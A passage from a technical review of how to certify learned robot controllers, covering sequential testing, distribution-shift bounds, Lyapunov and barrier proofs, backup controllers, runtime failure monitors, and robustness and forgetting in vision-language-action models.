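Engineers cannot shorten an ordinary 5% test by checking the results after every trial and stopping at the first significant one, because each check is another chance for a false positive. Checking five times at even intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. For the same reason, someone who planned 30,000 trials and saw one failure cannot extend the test to 47,400, the number the table's formula requires with one failure, and still claim 95% confidence.

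Methods based on betting avoid this. Suppose the engineer wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the opposite hypothesis, that the rate is 1% or more. Each success multiplies the stake by 1.00505 and each failure halves it. At a failure rate of exactly 1% the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

so the bets are fair, and at higher rates they lose money on average. A theorem by Ville shows that a stake in fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the engineer can stop at that moment and reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

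This takes 595 successes if there are no failures, and 733 if there is one. Staking everything on every trial would take only 299 successes, the same number that the formula for trials without failures gives, but the first failure would lose the entire stake and end the test.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine such bets with information from simulators, so that a real test can stop at any time. The related *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reports the tightest limits in nearly all its comparisons, which include a test of how accurately a Unitree G1 humanoid follows commands. Two of its studies used artificial simulators because their old robot data had no matching simulator.

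Early stopping is also useful for comparing two controllers. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator fixes the false-positive rate and a maximum number of trials in advance. After each trial, a precomputed rule determines whether to conclude that the controllers differ, stop without finding a difference, or continue testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to graded scores. In comparisons based on an earlier robot study, stopping early reduced the number of trials by 25% to 35%, or about 500 to 700 simulations.

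Comparing several controllers requires a further correction. Ten controllers form 45 pairs, and the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false result by 45, so each comparison has to meet a much stricter standard. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks many controllers with fewer trials and still lets the evaluator stop at any time.

### Trials that count for less than they seem

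All these calculations depend on how the trials were chosen, because repeating a trial under the same conditions adds less information than running one under new conditions. Suppose a robot always fails on 1% of floors and never on the others. An engineer tests it 100 times on each of ten floors. There is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that all 1,000 trials succeed, and the formula would then give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 1%. With one trial on each of 1,000 floors, a run without failures would be almost impossible. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly point out that a guarantee for the next episode in a new task can use only one episode from each sampled task.

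Choosing a controller by its test results also makes the limit on its failure rate unreliable. Suppose 50 saved copies each fail in 4% of episodes, and each gets 100 independent trials. A copy with no failures in its trials would get a limit of just under 3%, which is below its true failure rate. The chance of this is 1.7% for a single copy, but 57% for at least one of the 50. Engineers can give the chosen copy a fresh set of trials. Alternatively, they can divide the 5% allowed chance of error among the 50 copies, which raises the limit after 100 trials without a failure to 6.7%. PAC-Bayes control handles the same problem through its penalty. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their lowest failure rates may be optimistic, because they picked the best round of training from the test results.

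Repeated checks during training raise the chance that an unsafe controller passes at least one. If 20 successive controllers are all unsafe and each has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18%.

Any further training produces a different controller, and the limit established for the old one's failure rate does not apply to it. Over 1,000 episodes in one of He and colleagues' simulated tests, an updated system succeeded in 19 that the original had failed, but failed in eight that the original had completed. The overall success rate rose, but an engineer who relied on the old version in those eight situations would be worse off. Showing that an update causes new failures in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes again takes about 30,000 episodes without a new failure. That is practical in simulation, but on hardware it is a strong reason to freeze the controller between tests.

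### Allowing for a stated shift

The most common problem is that the conditions of use differ from those of the test. In Shi and colleagues' test, a simple walking controller survived 1,000 random pushes. This supports an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate under such pushes, but the same controller fell every time against an adversary.

Engineers can widen a limit to allow for differences between the test and actual use if they can say how large those differences might be. The simplest way uses the weights from importance sampling. If no condition is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most five times the rate in the test, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 1.5%.

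Majumdar and colleagues limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of conditions instead. If the divergence is at most D, and p is the limit on the failure rate in the test, the widened limit is the largest p′ for which

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln( (1 − p′)/(1 − p) ) ≤ D

In a test of this on the wheeled robot, the course changed from mostly small obstacles to obstacles of every size. The average obstacle radius grew by 11 cm, and D was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the limit on the collision rate was 7.0% without a shift and 19.7% with it. The actual rate on the harder course was about 8%. The widened limit is much higher than the actual rate because it has to cover every shift of that size, including one that makes the worst environments more common.

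The effect is greater for rare failures. With the same D, a limit of 0.3% grows to about 4.5%, which removes most of the benefit of running 1,000 trials without a failure.

Neither method gives a useful limit if the robot can meet a condition that had no chance of appearing in the test, because the ratio and the divergence are then infinite. Both methods also need the size of the shift as an input. Majumdar and colleagues knew it exactly because they had written both obstacle generators. For a robot in a new building, someone has to estimate it from data or from knowledge of the site, and the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

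## Proofs from a model, backup controllers and alarms during operation

Tests cover only some of the conditions a robot may meet, so they can always miss a failure. If engineers know the robot's equations and the size of the disturbances, they can sometimes prove that it won't fail anywhere in a range of states, including untested ones. The proof applies to the real robot only as far as the equations describe it accurately.

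### Checking a pole by hand

Take a simplified pole whose only state is its lean x, in degrees. Left alone, the lean grows by 20% per time step. The controller can push it back by up to 1° per step, and gusts change it by up to 0.2° either way:

x_next = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2

The controller uses u = −1.2x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. It cancels a small lean in one step and pushes at full strength against any lean above 0.83°.

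A Lyapunov function V is a quantity that keeps falling until the robot reaches its target. In a set S of states that the robot cannot leave, V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(x_next) < V(x) for every other x in S

For a model in continuous time, the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes. If we ignore the gusts for now, we can try V(x) = x². When the lean is above 0.83°, the controller leaves a lean of 1.2|x| − 1, which is less than |x| as long as |x| is below 5. The pole therefore returns upright from any lean under 5°. Control theorists call this set of starting states the region of attraction. A lean of 6° grows to 6.2° despite the full push.

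With gusts, the pole can't settle at exactly zero, but engineers can still prove that it never leans too far. A barrier function h is zero or positive in a safe set and negative at every forbidden state. It has to satisfy

if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x_next) ≥ 0 for every possible disturbance

Suppose the lean must never exceed 4°, and let h(x) = 4 − |x|. From 4°, the worst gust gives 1.2 × 4 − 1 + 0.2 = 4, and smaller leans end up below 4°, so the pole never exceeds the limit. The proof does not show that the pole returns upright, and a steady gust could hold it at 4° forever. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that such functions typically cover only two kinds of property, staying within a set and settling at a target.

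A barrier can also correct a learned controller during use. If the pole leans 3° and the controller outputs a push of 0.5° in the wrong direction, the lean could reach 3.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.3°. A filter would reduce the push to 0.2°, the smallest change that keeps the worst case within 4°.

Reachability analysis computes an envelope around all possible motions. If X_t is the set of states the robot could be in after t steps, the program computes a larger, simpler set X̂_t and checks that

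X̂_t contains X_t, and X̂_t contains no forbidden state, for every t up to T

For starts within 2° of upright, the largest possible lean after each step is 1.6°, 1.12°, 0.54° and then 0.2°, where it stays.

A program that bounds the lean and the push separately would miss this, because it has to allow for a push in the wrong direction. The envelope grows to 2.4 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.6° and then to 5.52°. That result is inconclusive because the envelope includes motions that cannot happen. Splitting the starting states into smaller ranges helps. For starts between 1° and 2°, the controller always pushes back at full strength, and the same method gives a range of 0° to 1.6°.

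### When the numbers are wrong

All three proofs depend on the growth rate of 1.2. Engineers who are less sure of it can prove safety for a range of rates instead. For rates between 1.1 and 1.4, the worst case is 1.4|x| − 1 + 0.2, and the largest lean the controller can keep from growing falls from 4° to 2°.

Data from the robot can win some of it back. Suppose the pole leans 2°, the controller pushes at full strength, and the next reading is 1.4°. The true rate must then satisfy

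|2a − 1 − 1.4| ≤ 0.2

so it lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and the safe region widens to 2.67°. If a reading rules out every candidate, the engineers' assumptions were wrong and the proof no longer applies.

Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, use this kind of narrowing to limit the total number of mistakes a robot makes while it learns. A mistake is any time step on which the robot misses a stated requirement, such as a lean below 1°. After every step, the program discards the candidate models that contradict the data, picks one of the rest, and applies a controller that engineers have designed for that model. Over unlimited time, the number of mistakes is at most

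M · (2γD/ρ + 1)

D is the size of the initial range of candidates, and ρ is the model error that the designed controllers tolerate. M is the most mistakes they make when the error stays within ρ. The number γ limits how far the program's choice can move as candidates are ruled out. If the program always picks a particular kind of central point, γ is half the number of unknown quantities. With two unknowns, D = 2, ρ = 0.5 and M = 3, the limit is 3 × (8 + 1) = 27 mistakes.

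The program may never find the true model, because it can keep using a wrong candidate as long as that candidate explains the data. Each time the data force it to move to another candidate, there is less room for further movement. The program also can't forget, because a candidate it has ruled out stays ruled out. By contrast, the Pong controller that Saunders and colleagues trained with penalties continued to have disasters at a steady rate.

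Ho and colleagues tested the method on 900 simulated cart-poles with different masses, lengths and friction. The controller had to swing the pole up from hanging, with noisy readings and no resets. Within 12 seconds it succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 99% for a controller that was given the true values. Within 50 seconds both succeeded in every case.

Even when the number of mistakes is limited, a single one may be too many for a robot that breaks when it falls. Ho and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the state can stray, but this limit grows exponentially with the initial uncertainty. Their method needs a known form for the equations and a working controller for every candidate.

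*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans a robot's route when engineers know the equations but have only recordings of the disturbances. The program uses the recordings to build a set of probability distributions that contains the true one with high confidence. It accepts a route only if the risk of collision is low enough under every distribution in the set. The margin for error can grow at each planned step by up to the factor by which the robot's dynamics can stretch small differences. For a simulated truck with a trailer, that factor was 1.21 per step, which over about 90 steps could multiply the initial margin by roughly 28 million.

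The planner therefore restarts from intermediate points, where it estimates the distribution again from unused samples. It found a certified route every time on five simulated systems with two to six states, but never found one without the fresh estimates. The routes produced no collisions in 5,000 further simulations on each system. The guarantee still requires that the recorded disturbances match those during operation.

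### Proofs for neural controllers

Nobody can check a neural controller by hand, so researchers usually train a second network to serve as its Lyapunov function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train the two together. Their Lyapunov function, V, rises from about 0 at the target towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. Much of the difficulty is choosing which states to train on. In the cart-pole task, the final region filled less than 1% of the training range, so random samples would nearly all have fallen outside it. The program instead looks for states on both sides of the current edge and extends the training range to cover every state that successful motions pass through.

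Next, a search looks for states where V fails to fall, and further training corrects these failures. When the search stops finding any, a verifier attempts the proof by computing an upper bound on the change in V over a box of states. If the bound is below zero, V falls everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

The search for violations was essential. When Li and colleagues trained controllers without it, every cart-pole motion they sampled reached the target, but an attack on the Lyapunov condition found violations in every controller. A violation means only that this V cannot be used to prove the robot won't fall.

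The cost of a proof rises steeply with the number of states. Dividing each state variable into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Li and colleagues' results reflect this growth:

| System | State variables | What they established | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and similar tasks | 2 | Reaches a small region around the target | 3–4 seconds |
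| Cart-pole | 4 | Reaches a small region around the target | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated flights reached the target | No proof |

In 2026, researchers made such proofs easier to compute but did not remove this obstacle. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks in which V is positive by design, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check, and leaves larger systems to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for bounded disturbances and covers six simulated systems, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints*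 (2026) found valid certificates in three to five dimensions on a benchmark where an earlier method found none.

Barrier functions can also be neural networks. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for one common type to be valid, so checking the condition can show whether a barrier is valid. A robot whose barrier fails the check may still be safe, because another barrier might work.

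Reachability tools can handle systems of a similar size. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran their program, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 standard problems. The required property appears to hold in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six. The largest systems in those six problems have six state variables, and one of them, a cruise-control task, took half a second. On a 12-variable quadrotor, CLIPPER and three of the others were inconclusive, and the remaining two did not support the problem. CLIPPER computed an envelope for a 12-variable aeroplane, but that aeroplane does not meet its specification. The number of variables isn't the only difficulty, since every program that could attempt a four-variable spacecraft-docking task also failed on it.

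These proofs apply to versions of the systems that move in fixed time steps. The step size matters because the failures Cyranka and colleagues proved for a pendulum controller appeared at some step sizes and not at others. The systems with proofs also have far fewer state variables than a four-legged robot with 12 motors, which has about 36.

*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) warns that if a controller keeps learning, a Lyapunov function trained only on the replay buffer may fail in states that later versions of the controller reach. The paper proposes drawing half of the training samples from the buffer, a third from the whole permitted range and a sixth from states where the Lyapunov condition comes closest to failing. Engineers would still have to repeat the proof after each update to the controller.

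A controller can also be built from measurements instead of a complete model. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network learned to hold an iron ball at a set height in a simulated system with three state variables, and a solver confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions held throughout a chosen region.

### A network that only proposes

A backup controller avoids the need to prove anything about the network. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned network with model predictive control. An ordinary predictive controller uses the robot's equations to compute the best safe plan for the next several steps, carries out the first step, and plans again. Computing a new plan at every step is slow, so the network proposes the plan instead, 10 or 20 steps long.

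Before the robot moves, a filter simulates the proposal. The plan has to respect every limit and end in a small region around the target, where a simple controller is known to be safe. Its cost J must also satisfy

J(proposal) ≤ J(backup) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If the proposal fails any of these tests, the robot follows the backup. This is the rest of the plan it was already following, with one step by the simple controller added at the end. As long as the robot starts with one safe plan and moves exactly as the equations predict, it always has another.

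The robot also reaches its target. Let V be the cost of the plan in use and ℓ the cost of the step just taken. The filter never lets the tolerance exceed a fraction η of that step's cost, so

V_next ≤ V − (1 − η)ℓ

Clement and colleagues set η to 0.9, so the plan's cost falls at each step by at least a tenth of that step's cost. V is in effect a Lyapunov function. The program computes it for one plan at a time instead of for every possible state, which is how the method can handle a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables.

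The proof holds for any network, however badly trained. A network that forgot a skill would produce more plans that the filter rejects, which would make the robot less efficient but not less safe. That makes the method attractive for controllers that keep learning.

Clement and colleagues tested the arm, a quadcopter, a vehicle among obstacles and a chain of masses, running 3,000 simulated episodes for each trained network. With the filter, every episode stayed within the limits and reached the target, and the robot used 97.2% to 99.1% of the network's proposals. Without the filter, the networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes. With no tolerance (ε = 0), the filter would have accepted only 4.4% of the arm's proposals. Each decision took less than half a millisecond, while solving the full planning problem took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average.

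With a good initial plan, the backup alone did almost as well as full planning. The network helped most when the initial plan was safe but inefficient. On the arm, the control cost of following such a plan was 71% higher than with full planning. With the network's proposals, it was 5% higher.

In these tests the simulated robot followed the planning equations exactly. On a real robot, a gust or a sensor error could lead to a state from which the stored plan no longer works, and the guarantee does not cover noisy measurements. Engineers can plan with tighter limits to allow for bounded errors, but the robot then moves more cautiously. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, Clement and colleagues checked the safety of the final region only on a dense sample of states, so the guarantee for those two depends on that check.

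### Alarms when no model is good enough

No one has reliable equations for a rope that a robot is folding, or for every object in a kitchen. In such cases, a monitor can watch the robot and raise an alarm when its behaviour becomes unusual. The monitor computes a score during each run, and engineers have to decide how high the score can go before it triggers the alarm.

Conformal prediction sets that threshold from a small number of successful runs. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs. If another successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. A threshold at the highest of the 19 scores therefore limits false alarms to 5%. In general, with M runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score in place

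(M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

counting from the lowest. Ten runs can guarantee a rate no lower than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

This limits false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions, but doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor catches. That number depends on the score, and researchers can only find it by measuring. Both monitors described here watched controllers that had learned by imitating people, not by trial and error.

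*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, first published in 2024. It is used with controllers that plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each time, Sentinel samples many possible plans and measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlap. It adds up these changes during the run, and a high total means that the robot's plans are inconsistent. A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place, so a vision-language model uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. Either part can raise the alarm.

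In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Sentinel caught every erratic failure and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. Where most failures were calm, comparing plans caught only 44% of failures, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. By the formula for clean trials, ten out of ten is still consistent with missing up to 26% of failures.

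An unusual scene does not always lead to failure. When Agia changed the size of the box, monitors that only compared camera images with familiar ones raised an alarm in every run, including those that succeeded.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, reduce this problem by requiring two warning signs at once. One is an unfamiliar observation. To detect it, they train a network on successful runs to copy the output of a fixed random network, which it does poorly for observations unlike those it trained on. The other sign is uncertainty about what to do, which they measure by the entropy of the controller's sampled actions. A confident controller may sample very different actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but these form a few tight clusters and the entropy stays low. It rises when the samples form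 no clear clusters. They tested the monitor on three simulated and two real tasks, with three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment of the run | 91% | 35% | No |
| A band around the typical score | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| One constant value | 59% | 13% | Yes |

The paper's headline result comes from the first row, which has no guarantee. The other false-alarm rates are also above the 1% to 10% limits that Römer and colleagues set. These rates do not contradict the theorem, because it does not cover the altered objects and positions included in the tests. The researchers also used the same runs to train the monitor and to set its thresholds, although the theorem requires separate runs.

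False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 1% of episodes, a monitor with the rates in the first row would raise about 9 correct alarms and 347 false ones in 1,000 episodes. People might soon ignore its alarms. A monitor with the constant threshold would raise about 6 correct alarms and 129 false ones.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Sentinel's alarm took 9.6 seconds on average in the chair task, and its vision-language model alone needed about 14 seconds to answer a query. That may be fast enough to stop an arm before it drops something, but the adversary that Shi and colleagues trained toppled a walking robot in 1.4 seconds. A walking robot also needs a safe response to the alarm, because cutting the power would make it fall.

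Agia notes that a guarantee on the share of failures caught would require recordings of failed runs. Engineers could search for failures in simulation, record them, and set a threshold that most of the failed runs exceed. The guarantee would cover only failures like the recorded ones. Training the controller further can also change its scores, so engineers would have to record new runs and reset the threshold after each update.

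## Pretrained robot models since 2024: do they still forget and still break

Most pretrained robot models, like the controllers that Sentinel monitors, first learn by imitating people. A pretrained robot model is a large network that learns from many recorded demonstrations before engineers adapt it to a particular task. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Some of these models forget very little when they learn new tasks by trial and error, but how much they forget depends heavily on the training method. Many still fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres.

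### Imitation first, then trial and error

Developers usually start with a network that already links images and text, and train it on recordings of robots doing tasks correctly. For each recorded observation o, training raises the probability of the demonstrated action a* by minimizing the average of

−log π(a*|o)

Training on recordings requires no reward and no risky exploration, but the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from the model's own mistakes. Many models predict a series of actions at once and carry out several of them before processing new camera images.

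Reinforcement learning can then improve the model. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The robot makes a group of eight attempts and earns a reward only for success. An attempt with return R has the advantage

(R − μ)/σ

where μ is the group's average return and σ its standard deviation. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, six successes out of eight give each success an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. The program then adjusts the probabilities of the actions with PPO's clipped objective. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Imitation has to come first so that the model succeeds at least occasionally.

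These models can have billions of weights, and changing all of them is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. Freezing W₀ doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps its old skills, because its actions depend on the sum W₀ + BA.

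### Moving the camera, the arm or the object

Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists four models with scores between 97.1% and 98.6%. But the test closely resembles the training. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues found that in six of one group of ten LIBERO tasks, the object to pick up is in the same place in all 50 test episodes, within 0.7 mm of its position in the training demonstrations.

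*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one kind of condition at a time. For example, it moved the camera up to twice as far away, altered the arm's starting joint angles, and added or moved objects. The table shows success rates for three models, of which only RIPT-VLA had also trained by reinforcement learning.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 97.5% | 94.2% |
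| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 58.3% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 36.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 80.1% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 87.9% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% |

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps when the main camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of episodes under that change. Two changes in conditions together did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

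Training on varied scenes also helps, but more with some changes than others. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, its overall success rate under the changes rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was altered.

Newer models have improved on these results. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that succeeds in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tests overall and in 96.2% of those with an altered starting pose. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeds in 85.7% overall in the same comparison. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

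The drop in success that *LIBERO-Plus* reports for changed layouts combines the effects of adding objects and moving them, and moving the target did much more damage. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% when the target object was in a new position, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. The arm tended to reach toward where the object had been in training, even when the researchers had removed it.

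Moving an object can put it out of the robot's reach, so a low score may partly reflect impossible placements. Ide and colleagues avoided this by moving objects 4 to 12 cm and keeping only the placements where another model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in about 98% of the standard episodes. At the new placements, X-VLA succeeded in 22.1% and π0.5 in 89.5%.

π0.5 did this well only after a change of setting. By default it carries out 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds of movement, before it looks again, and its success at the new placements was then only 40.2%. Looking after every ten actions raised it to 89.5%. X-VLA gained nothing there from looking more often. In another simulator, it failed every time when it looked after five actions and succeeded in 94% of episodes when it looked after 30. Engineers therefore have to test this setting for each model and robot.

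### Does the model read the instruction?

A model's success rate can stay nearly the same when instructions are reworded either because it can interpret many phrasings or because the text doesn't affect its actions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. Zhou and colleagues found that a string of random letters produced almost the same movements as a real instruction.

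Ide and colleagues got a different result on LIBERO's Goal tasks. When they replaced a task's instruction with one for another task, every model carried out the requested task in at least 75.8% of episodes and never carried out the original one. The results probably differ because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a model has to read the instruction to know what to do. When each training scene always comes with the same task, a model can tell what to do from the images alone.

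A model can also follow instructions and still perform worse when they contain irrelevant words. The LIBERO-Plus software had added technical settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to the instructions in 85% of its tests. Removing them raised the success rate of one version of SmolVLA, a small model, from 7.3% to 59.0% on one group of tasks. The success rates of eight larger or differently built models changed by at most 8.2 percentage points. Some published differences in robustness to camera or lighting changes therefore partly reflected how models reacted to the stray text.

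### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Reinforcement learning made little difference in *LIBERO-Plus*, where RIPT-VLA did about as well as OpenVLA-OFT under every change. Reinforcement learning did better in a more controlled comparison, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026), which started every version from the same OpenVLA model and trained only a LoRA correction. One version imitated 2,000 demonstrations, and others practised with PPO in a simulator. The tests covered the training conditions and 15 changed environments.

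| Training | Familiar conditions | Changed images | Changed language | Changed execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Imitation, then PPO for 1 million steps | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO held close to the imitating model, 1 million steps | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |

Imitation averaged 62% across all the changed environments, and the longer PPO run averaged 77%. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues found a similar gap, about 55% against 75%. Nearly all of the gain came from language and execution, with only two points from changed images. Trial and error exposes a robot to the results of its own mistakes, which may explain the better execution, but it doesn't expose the robot to images that the training simulator never produces.

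The method in the last row reached the same result with half the practice. During PPO training, it penalized the controller for departing from the version that had learned by imitation, and reduced this penalty to zero by step 300,000. Simply continuing training from the imitation-trained version worked less well, and success under changed execution stayed near 50%. Most of these results are averages over two training runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

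### Skills that fade before the robot needs them

Further training can damage a pretrained controller even when there is only one new task. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide the task's states into those close to the start and those far from it. Early in fine-tuning, the robot visits only the close states. Because the same weights control its behaviour in both, training on the close states also changes what it does in the far ones, and no data from the far states corrects the damage. By the time the robot reaches them, it has lost the skill it had there from pretraining.

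One demonstration used a simulated arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained controller could already do the last two tasks, but with ordinary SAC training it forgot them while learning the first two. It ended up no better than a controller trained from scratch.

The best remedy was to save states from pretraining, along with the old controller's actions in them, and penalize the new controller for acting differently in those states. The arm then completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to important weights, helped less.

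A similar penalty computed on the states the robot was currently visiting failed completely, because it made the robot copy the old controller in situations that controller had never learned to handle. The same penalty worked best in the dungeon game NetHack, where it raised a pretrained controller's score from about 5,000 to 10,000. That controller was an imperfect copy of an expert program and rarely got past the first level, but its behaviour on that level was worth keeping.

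Ide and colleagues found a similar loss in π0.5, which, unlike these controllers, is a vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned it by imitation on individual tasks that it could already do. None of the new demonstrations started with the object in one of the moved placements used in testing. On one task, success at those placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7% but stayed at 100% in the standard episodes, so testing only the standard episodes would have missed the forgetting.

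Success at the moved placements fell in all 21 combinations of task and training method. A change in how the program scaled its inputs and outputs could have caused part of the loss, but a large loss remained when the researchers kept the scaling fixed. Training on LIBERO's own human demonstrations caused a much smaller loss, averaging 6.6 points.

### How far a controller moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that forgetting depends on how far training moves a controller from its old behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

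KL(π_new‖π_old) = average of log( π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) )

where the average is over states and over the actions the new controller takes in them. According to Hu and colleagues, who summarize the argument, learning from the controller's own attempts keeps this distance small.

A hypothetical robot grasps a mug by the handle 69% of the time, by the rim 30% and from below 1%. On a new kind of mug, the handle grasp fails and the other two work. Through trial and error, the robot will usually discover that the rim works, because it tries the rim more often than it grasps from below. If it ends up always using the rim, its divergence from its old behaviour is ln(1/0.30) = 1.2. If it instead imitates a person who always grasps from below, the divergence is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. Both controllers handle the new mug, but imitation changes the old behaviour much more.

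Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that the states matter. A controller can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task and still drift on the old ones. They prove that the average reward on an old task changes by at most

B·√(H·D/2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of output steps, and D is the average divergence per step, KL(π_old‖π_new), measured on the old task with outputs from the old controller. If B = 1 and H = 100, the loss is at most 7 percentage points when D is 0.0001. When D is 0.02, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of the reward and so rules out no amount of loss.

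In the robot arm experiment, copying the old controller helped when done on states from pretraining but failed when done on current ones, which supports their point. Measuring the distance on new data is a reasonable shortcut only if the old and new tasks are similar.

### Five tasks in a row with little forgetting

Hu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-weight model, on five LIBERO tasks one after another. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and took no measures against forgetting. On the libero-spatial tasks, average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%. Success on tasks already learned fell by only 0.3 points on average as the model trained on later ones (this is backward transfer with the sign reversed). Training on all five tasks together raised success to 85.8%.

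Success on five related tasks that the robot had not practised also rose, by 5.6 points. Elastic weight consolidation caused about as little forgetting but reached only 66.1% success on the training tasks, because it restricted new learning. The pattern held in two other groups of LIBERO tasks, with other models and simulators, and in a sequence of 30 tasks, though all the experiments were in simulation.

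They credit the large pretrained model, low-rank updates and on-policy learning together, and tested this by changing one at a time:

| Version | Final success | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small network | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |

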